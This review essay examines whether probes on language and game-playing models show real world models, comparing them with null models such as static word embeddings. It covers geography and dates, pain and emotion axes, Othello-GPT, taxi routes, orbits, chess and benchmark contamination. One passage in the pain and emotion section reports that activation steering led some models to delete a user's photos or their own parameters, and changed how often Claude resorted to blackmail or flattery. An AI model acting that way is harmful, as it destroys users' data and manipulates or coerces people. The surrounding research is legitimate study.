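GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, starts from counts of how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large collection of text. It then fits a vector to each word, often of 300 numbers, so that the dot product of two words' vectors approximates the logarithm of their count, after a correction for how common each word is. Word2Vec gets similar vectors by training them to predict which words occur near each other. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings.

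Researchers represent a name or a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. This discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. It also ignores context, since "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

### Maps and timelines

Researchers disagree about whether language models, Llama 2 in particular, contain maps. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 the names of places and historical figures and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The probes were accurate on names they hadn't trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models learn something more coherent and grounded than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

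Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static embeddings, using the original 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and the same split into training and test names. The table gives the R² on the test names.

| Representation | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
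| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The word-vector figures exclude names with no word in the vocabulary, which are 8% to 15% of the places and 2% to 3% of the people. Averaged word vectors still account for about half of the variation in both coordinates and year of death. Llama 2 scores 0.29 to 0.32 higher than fastText, the best of the three sets of word vectors, on coordinates and 0.21 to 0.26 higher on year of death.

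The words that appear around a place name indicate roughly where the place is. In GloVe, the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western place names are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "mozambican" and "dengue". The similarity of these words to a place name correlates with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

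On a strict reading of the "learned" condition, Llama 2 learned even the half that static embeddings can reproduce, because GloVe vectors are not part of its input. The model receives a name as a series of token numbers, which contain no geography, and it had to learn its own word vectors from text. But Gurnee and Tegmark also argued that the model has something beyond superficial statistics, and only the margin over static embeddings can support that claim.

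The margin comes from Llama 2's layers, which process each name in context. Barenholtz averaged the 7-billion-parameter model's input vectors for each name and got 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as with the static embeddings.

### Countries and centuries

It is harder to say what that processing adds, because a high R² doesn't require a map. Barenholtz shows this with an oracle, an imaginary predictor that is given each place's country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It has no information about where a place lies within its country, yet its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama 2 model.

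For historical figures, an oracle given only the century of death has an R² that rounds to 1.00. If deaths were spread evenly over each century, the oracle's errors would have a standard deviation of about 29 years. The standard deviation of the years of death is roughly 450 years, so the unexplained share of the variance would be (29 ÷ 450)², or 0.4%.

A linear probe can turn country labels into coordinates by itself. Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are relative to one another. The probe trains on tens of thousands of places with known coordinates, so it can memorise where each country is. It will then place new towns in France correctly, although only the probe contains France's location.

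If this is what happens, accuracy should disappear when the probe has never seen any place from the region. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and every representation did worse than always predicting the average. Llama 2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when all the places were split at random. The test is harsh, though, because a probe that has never seen the Americas has to predict longitudes outside the range of its training data. Longitude also isn't a linear function of position on a globe, so a network could represent the globe accurately and still fail.

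Llama 2 did slightly better than the static embeddings on dates. When the probe had to predict years of death in a period missing from its training data, R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but negative for the static embeddings. For the three middle periods, where the probe had examples from before and after the gap, Llama 2's median errors were 97 to 133 years and GloVe's were 156 to 183. Separate labels for each century wouldn't help the probe with a period it had never seen, so the language models' activations seem to contain some information about the order of periods.

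Another test is whether a probe can order places within one country. With Llama 2, the correlations between predicted and true positions were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz describes all the representations as poor at this, with Llama 2 the least poor. For dates within a single century, no representation had a correlation above 0.14.

A further analysis in the same study found more local geography in Llama 2. Barenholtz subtracted from its activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had probably captured little local detail because predicting the right country raises R² much more. Also subtracting what the static embeddings could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama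 2 therefore contains a moderate amount of information about location within countries, and most of it can't be predicted linearly from the static embeddings.

Data from a single country would make this easier to test. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces to Llama 2's activations for 17,381 places in the mainland United States and for 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. Knowing the country wouldn't help with these places, though knowing the state might. Barenholtz didn't run static embeddings on the American places or the release dates, so the margin there is unknown.

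### One vector for each entity

Averaging word vectors gives two people with the same name the same vector, and it reduces the name of a person or place to a loose collection of words. These problems have little to do with maps, and Barenholtz removed them with Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. Wikipedia2Vec trains each vector to predict both the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The next table covers only places and people with such a vector, and these are easier for every representation.

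| Representation | R²: latitude / longitude | Median error: places | R²: year of death | Median error: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

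Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama 2 on year of death, which is true by R². But Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the article vectors, and Llama 2's is less than a third. R² doesn't reflect most of Pythia's advantage because it depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset greater precision on most places.

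The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. They are given the identity of each person or place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test data. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once it is clear who or what a name refers to. This leaves open whether language models use such associations or something closer to a map.

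### Pain and emotion

The same null model applies to claims about inner states. In September 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote pain sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, painless sensations and neutral topics. The axis is the difference between the average activations for the pain sentences and the controls, after some statistical cleaning. Barenholtz built the same kind of axis from averaged word vectors and used AUROC to measure how well it separated new sentences.

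| Comparison | Keywords | Word vectors | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and controls, main set | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain and controls, more uniform wording | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Pain and intense positive experiences | not tested | 0.66–0.71 | separated by every model |

An independent review found that keyword classifiers did much worse than the language models, and concluded that the separation didn't depend on vocabulary. But the word vectors close about half of that gap, so the keyword test was too weak a null model. The word vectors do poorly at telling pain from intense pleasure or excitement, which all the language models could do. This difference is better evidence for the language models than the main comparison, where using the best of many layers also raises their scores.

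It was also unclear whether the axis represents pain in particular or distress in general. The controls subtracted from the pain sentences included the fear sentences, which pushes the pain axis away from a fear axis built in a similar way. With these controls, the cosine similarity between the two axes averaged only 0.12, which suggested that they were distinct. In a second version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues built both axes by subtracting neutral sentences, and the similarity rose to 0.58. With GloVe vectors, it rises in the same way, from 0.05 to 0.61.

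Sofroniew and colleagues took more care to exclude vocabulary in their April 2026 study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or any direct synonym, and could still identify the emotions from its activations. They hadn't released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories written by another language model to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors assigned 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even the vectors for the emotions' names, with no training stories, scored 28% to 33%.

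Stories written without the word "grief" can still mention funerals, tears and empty chairs, so banning the word excludes less than it seems to. The experiment doesn't measure Claude's margin over the word vectors, because nobody compared the two on the same stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Averaged word vectors are of little use there, so those scenarios are better evidence about Claude than the stories are.

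### Evidence that word vectors cannot match

All these comparisons concern what a probe can read. Li and colleagues separately require that, in a causal world model, the represented state affect the output in a predictable way. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review so far was favourable. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at another made it write unfavourable text. A table of word vectors has no output to change, so it can't serve as a null model for results like this.

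Much of the evidence for the pain and emotion axes is causal. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain axis to a model's activations, the model wrote about its own worthlessness and failure, and some models chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own parameters. Intervening on the emotion axes changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattery. Barenholtz does not challenge these findings and considers causal tests a further source of evidence about language models.

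Causal tests need their own null models, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, because Korznikov and colleagues found that even autoencoders with fixed random directions did fairly well at editing facts. A push may also work by changing which words are likely. If it makes "hurt" and "worthless" more likely, it will produce sentences about suffering, whatever else it does. Word choice less easily explains why a model would delete photos.

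For probes, Barenholtz recommends items whose words suggest the wrong answer, in effect a diagnostic set. Moscow, Idaho, would be a suitable item. A linear probe on averaged vectors must place the town exactly halfway between its predictions for "Moscow" and for "Idaho", whereas a network that represents the town's location should place it in Idaho.

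## Do networks trained on games, routes and orbits beat the null models?

Games, street maps and orbits are easier to study than a language model's representation of geography or pain, because researchers can compute the true state at every step and control what the network receives. Nobody knows exactly what the language model's representation should contain. The best-known claims about world models come from networks trained on games, routes and orbits. Most of these studies include a null model, though often a weak one.

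### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT only lists of moves. They represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed which squares are neighbours.

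They trained one version on the 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%. Their null model, the same network with random parameters, had an error rate of 93.29%. Beating this null model rules out very little, because any useful training would do it. An n-gram model, or a list of the squares that are most often legal at each move number, would have been a stronger comparison.

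They also tested whether the network had memorised its games. Every game begins with one of four moves, so they removed all games that begin with C5 from the training set, a quarter of the game tree. The network still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% before. An exact-match table would score zero on the withheld games, since none of their sequences occurs in training, but the capacity calculation had already ruled out storing every game. A network that had learned only local patterns could also pass this test, because the withheld games involve the same squares and kinds of flip as the others.

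Probes on the activations then predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The table shows the lowest error rate across the network's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The null model accounts for nearly half of the apparent success, because even a network with random weights preserves information about which squares the players have used. The trained network beats it by about 24 points when the probe has a hidden layer but by only 6 when the probe is linear, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* later found a linear representation by describing each disc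 as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A small margin can therefore mean that the researchers described the state differently from how the network represents it.

To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions and counted every wrong or missing move. The network averaged 0.12 errors on 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 0.06 on 1,000 that cannot. Under the null, which left the activations unchanged, the predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the altered boards.

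The impossible positions are particularly good evidence because no game leads to them, so the network can't have stored the answers. A push of the same size in a random direction would have been a stricter null, but a random disturbance seems unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board the experimenters had chosen.

### Are local rules enough?

The network could still be using many small rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis that found "bags of heuristics" in an Othello network rather than a coherent world model.

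Local rules and a board representation are compatible, because local rules determine whether a move is legal. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, the next squares hold one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. Counting every starting square, direction and length gives 960 such patterns, and a network that encoded all of them could identify the legal moves on any board, given the colour of each disc. Working out those colours from a list of moves is harder, because a disc can change colour many times. The interventions suggest that the network derives legal moves from something like a board, but they don't show whether it computes that board by a general procedure or by rules of thumb.

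*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tests the board representation by applying new probing methods to several language models. Vafa and colleagues tested it by examining how a network learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and across the sets of labels, its answers for different boards should differ about as often as expected by chance. The team scored both properties, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

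In ordinary game records, two sequences that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that only recognised the set of moves would seem to recognise the board in this test. To rule this out, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves.

The null model was a network of the same type with random parameters, fine-tuned on the same labels. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, and the untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. Training on millions of games gave the transformer no advantage on this test. Training made the other four types of network better at treating the same board alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

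The trained transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 for telling such boards apart and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This makes sense because the training task required only the legal moves.

Other results in the same study are more favourable. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers to predict after each move which player had more discs, the one already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. When the task was to predict which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on moves had evidently produced useful information about the board, even though the transformer didn't use it when it had only 100 arbitrary labels to learn from.

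### Two routes to the same place

In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues proposed a different test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which needs no access to activations and no fine-tuning. It applies wherever a finite set of states determines what may come next. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible for both. If they are at different intersections, some continuation is possible for one but not the other. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations in the first case and different ones in the second.

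An invented game shows why checking single moves is not enough. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A null model that ignores the grid and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Only a continuation long enough to fill a column can expose this flaw.

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the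 true shortest route in 97% of cases.

| Network | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Some continuations are valid from one state but not from another. The last column is the share of these that the network also accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. The table needs both this column and the one before it, because a null model that always gave the eight compass directions equal probability would score 100% for treating the same state alike and 0% for telling states apart.

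The random-walk network's 50% should also be interpreted with care, because the test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first route, and the network failed if it gave any step of any of them a probability of 1% or less after the second route. Suppose each continuation has 25 turns and one turn in a thousand falls at or below that threshold. The network would then fail about 53% of the time. The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 79% for treating the same state alike and 97% for telling states apart, which looks much more like a coherent map. The shortest-route network scored only 36% and 29% at the lower threshold.

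They used an unusual null model, the correct structure plus noise, to test whether the network had the right map and just made occasional slips. They took correct routes from the true map, corrupted some turns at random to match the random-walk network's error rate, and reconstructed a street map from the result. This map resembled Manhattan far more closely than the one reconstructed from the network's own routes, which had streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random slips therefore don't explain the network's errors.

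Vafa and colleagues report no null model for finding routes. There are about 21 million possible pairs of start and destination, so the 2.9 million shortest routes cover at most 14% of them, and an exact-match table would fail on the new pairs. A table that reused stretches of similar trips might do much better. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 97% requires a map.

### Detours and adversarial moves

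Forcing a network to take detours can reveal whether it keeps track of its location. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The replacement was chosen at random or, in adversarial detours, was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Network | No detours | Random, 1% of turns | Random, 10% | Adversarial, 1% | Adversarial, 10% |
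|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 66% | 6% |
| Altered shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of trips that long will include at least one. The shortest-route network's success rate fell by 30 points, so it probably failed on most trips with even one detour. Adversarial detours did little more damage than random ones, which suggests that leaving the expected route was enough to make the network lose track of its position. When half the turns were detours, the random-walk network still had a success rate of 97% with random detours and 93% with adversarial ones. When 75% of the turns were detours, these rates fell to 74% and 51%.

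The two Othello-GPT networks differed in a similar way. With adversarial replacements for 10% of moves, the network trained on random games completed 99% of its games legally and the championship network only 1%. With random replacements, the figures were 97% and 5%. The championship network's collapse is less dramatic than these figures suggest, because it already made an illegal prediction 5.17% of the time on ordinary human games. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. It completed games legally without replacements because its own moves could keep the game in positions where it predicted well.

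### Orbits without gravity

For planets, a null model for Newton's physics already exists, because Johannes Kepler had found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predict where a planet will be, but they don't mention force. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, which also answers questions that Kepler's rules can't:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

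Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. One of their null models predicted a planet's average position, and another repeated its latest position. Comparing the squared errors of these two null models shows that repeating the latest position would itself give an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of the latest-position model one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

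That margin rules out very crude prediction but not Kepler's method. A program that fitted an ellipse and continued along it at the right speed would predict the simulated orbits almost perfectly, so accurate predictions are no evidence that a network has learned Newtonian mechanics.

Vafa and colleagues tested for that by fine-tuning the transformer to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the transformer's predictions. In five samples of the data, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

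They also checked that the task was possible by giving an "oracle" the true positions, velocities and masses. Its predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples. The oracle was a nearest-neighbour table that predicted the force from the two most similar stored cases. It contained no law of gravitation, so passing the test requires access to the right state but doesn't require a stored formula.

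The comparison gives the oracle an advantage, because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer can't infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two labelled forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the solar system experiment, they also scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, which removes the effect of its mass. The transformer failed there too, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the Othello experiments, the orbit study didn't include an untrained transformer as a null model, which would have been fine-tuned on the same forces. We therefore can't tell whether training on orbits helped at all, though we know it didn't produce the right law.

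Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network's input was encoded. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with a random vector for each bin, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so imperfectly. After training, a linear probe on the vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't have accurate distances.

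Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up over many predictions. Transformers given a long history of positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, while those restricted to the most recent positions developed representations of force. The simulated systems all had the same gravitational strength, so this result concerns how force depends on position, not on mass.

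It also needs a demanding null model, because force is easy to read from three successive positions. If a planet's position is recorded at regular intervals of length Δt, its acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ Δt²

and acceleration is proportional to force. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that kept the last two positions and had worked out the next one, even if it had done so by continuing an ellipse. Transformers with a long history are a useful comparison, since they predict the next position too, but they may not keep the last two positions in an equally readable form.

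### Chess games without a check

The taxi and orbit studies change the task after training, whereas Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed a situation from the training data. They trained chess networks with 9.7 to 163 million parameters only on games without a check, about 9% of the games in their collection, and tested them at the first check of new games. A player in check must move the king to safety, capture the attacking piece or block the attack, and the training games contained no examples of a player responding to check.

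A network could do fairly well here just by ranking popular moves higher, so Marosi and Antal built pairs of boards on which this doesn't work. On both boards, the same piece stands on the same square and can make the same two moves, A and B. On the first board, A ends the check and B leaves the king under attack. On the second, it is the other way round. A network gets the pair right only if it ranks A above B on the first board and B above A on the second.

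Any ranking that ignores the board puts A and B in the same order both times, so it gets one board right and one wrong and scores zero. Tossing a separate coin for each board would score 25%. The table gives the range of scores over four network sizes. It also shows how often the network's top-ranked legal reply was the one the human player chose, which is a more common measure.

| System | Chose the human's reply | Right on both boards | Probability given to legal moves |
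|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among legal replies | 29% | 25% | not applicable |
| Ranking by move frequency | 41% | 0% | not applicable |
| Networks trained without checks | 65–68% | 65–78% | 45–52% |
| Networks trained on all games | 68–71% | 93–97% | 85–91% |

The frequency ranking orders moves by how often each side plays them in the training games. It explains part of the networks' success in choosing the human's reply but none of their success on the paired boards, so the networks must be using the position. Some of the 18,701 pairs share a game, which could inflate the result, but the networks still scored 57% to 72% when Marosi and Antal used each game only once.

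Marosi and Antal also compared moves that block the attack with moves by the same piece that leave the king in danger. The smallest network trained without checks preferred the block 77% of the time, compared with 56% for the frequency ranking. Yet these networks gave only about half of their probability to legal moves, so they had not learned that ending the check is compulsory. Their preference could come from heuristics that are useful in any game, such as protecting a piece under attack. A null model that took the board as input and applied such heuristics would test this explanation. A score of zero for systems that ignore the board doesn't rule it out.

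A further experiment suggests that the networks learn about check piecemeal. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest network on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves in such positions rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after training on ordinary moves. If the network had learned the general rule that every check must end, it should have improved in both kinds of position. They ran this experiment once, and trained only one check-free network of each size.

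The researchers also used a form of control task. They started with networks that had read ordinary games but received no training signal from replies to check. They taught some copies the true replies and others a scrambled version, in which a fixed code replaced each correct move with another. A network starting from scratch needed about the same amount of data for both. The trained networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled version as for the true one, so what they had already learned was specific to real chess and not just a general readiness to learn.

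### Legal moves, readable state and consistent state

These studies reach different verdicts partly because they test different claims. To make legal moves, a network needs only enough information to avoid mistakes, and in the game with 1,000-disc columns it needs none. Its state is readable if a probe can recover the position from its activations, and consistent if its predictions depend on the position and not on the route to it. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games makes legal predictions 94.8% of the time, and a probe reads 90.6% of squares correctly from its activations. But in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 test, it never treated two routes to the same board alike, while the version trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time.

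Even that 98% doesn't show that the network tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues took their boards from positions that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games rarely reach the same position except in the opening. The sequences leading to each board would therefore mostly contain the same moves in a different order, a shortcut that the 2025 study deliberately excluded. A null model that recognised only which moves had been played, and not their order, could pass this half of the test. It would have more trouble with the other half, where the network scored 100%, because that half requires telling different boards apart by their legal continuations.

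Whether a network's state counts as readable also depends on how much of it a probe must get right. The best probe on Othello-GPT misclassified about 1.7% of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only a third of the time. Chess-World-Model avoids this ambiguity by requiring the whole state to be correct.

The training data probably explain much of the difference in consistency. A network trained only on shortest routes or expert games can do well by recognising typical sequences, since few sequences lead to each state. Random play and random walks reach the same state in many ways, which makes it more useful to keep track of the state. The random datasets were also much larger, with about 180 times as many games for Othello and 31 times as many routes for the taxis. But more data alone may not be enough. The network trained on altered shortest routes had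 over ten times as many examples as the one trained on true shortest routes, yet it was no better at recognising that two routes had led to the same place.

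## Do high scores on reasoning tests survive the null models?

The researchers who trained networks on chess, routes and orbits knew what their training data contained, but outsiders don't know what the leading language models were trained on. The questions in popular reasoning tests have been on the web for years, often next to worked solutions. If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, a problem known as contamination, even a lookup table could pass the test.

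*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 models' scores on original test questions and on paraphrases of them. Both versions require the same skill, so a higher score on the original wording suggests memory. To check the method, the study also uses 74 copies of Llama 2 7B with known training histories. Some had trained on the test questions, some on paraphrases, and a control group only on the legitimate training questions. Contamination raised scores but seldom changed the order of the models. A ranking can therefore be sound even when its scores are too high, but a sound ranking does little to support using a score as evidence of reasoning.

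Paraphrased questions don't always expose memorisation, because the training data may contain the same question in several wordings. Researchers therefore also test models on altered versions of known problems, newly generated problems, and problems that nobody has solved. In the next table, "stored answers" means a nearest-neighbour table, and "stored method" means a memorised series of steps with blanks for the numbers.

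| Test item | Are stored answers enough? | Is a stored method enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Known problem with new names | Yes | Yes |
| Known problem with new numbers | No | Yes |
| Known problem with an irrelevant clause added | Yes | Only if the clause doesn't disturb it |
| Newly generated problem | No | Yes, if the type is familiar |
| Unsolved problem | No | Only if an existing method happens to work |

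### Altered versions of known problems

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,800 school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. One template is about how long someone needs to peel and cook some food. If the person peels 6 shrimps a minute and cooks them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, 90 shrimps take 90 ÷ 6 + (90 ÷ 30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If the person peels 5 a minute and cooks batches of 20 for 15 minutes each, 100 shrimps take 95 minutes, but a lookup table that had stored the first version would still return 45.

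Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original problems was above the model's typical score on the new sets, as expected from contamination. The drop from the original problems to the new sets was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

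If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, a result of 21 or more out of 25 would occur less than once in 2,000 tries. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those are slightly easier than their variants, most models would score lower on the variants without having memorised anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges to reduce this risk.

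They also took the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Chance alone could produce differences of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best score across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points higher than its worst.

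The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. Stored answers are a poor explanation for these drops, because a table that matched the altered problem to the original would still return the right answer. A surface heuristic such as "use every number in the question" explains them better.

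Those models are two years old, and stronger ones have done much better on altered problems. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tests 34 models on reworded high-school problems. Smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds distracting context to the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o-mini's score collapsed, but those of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

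*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models lost far more, and some scored zero on certain changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but its answers showed that it had mostly refused to process prompts with manipulated symbols. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken this drop for strong evidence of memorisation.

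Most studies fill in their templates at random, so a small average drop in accuracy can hide variants that a model handles badly. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the hardest variants instead. They measured how far a model's written solution departed from its correct solutions to other variants of the same problem, then changed the values in the blanks one at a time to increase that distance. Accuracy dropped up to five times as much as it did with random variants. They tested only older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The search also uses the model's own responses to choose the variants, so the figure is a worst case, and a system that knows the method but occasionally slips in arithmetic would have one too.

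### New problems and inconsistent answers

A model cannot have memorised a newly generated problem. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly created planning tasks, which require finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best specialised planning program solved 234, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

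The names of objects and actions could still have helped, because a model can guess from ordinary language what people do with a truck or a crate. Corrêa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all meaningful names obscured. Performance fell, but Gemini remained competitive with the best planners. Neither stored plans nor word meanings can explain that result, though the model may well have learned general planning methods from its training data.

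New questions can also reveal unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when every repeat and variant had to be right.

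The models' failures on some versions of a question don't show that they had memorised the others, even though anyone who really understood the question should get every version right. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed questions for the test, so the models had no published answers to recall. A lookup table also gives the same answer each time someone repeats a question, so it wouldn't explain inconsistent answers to repeated questions.

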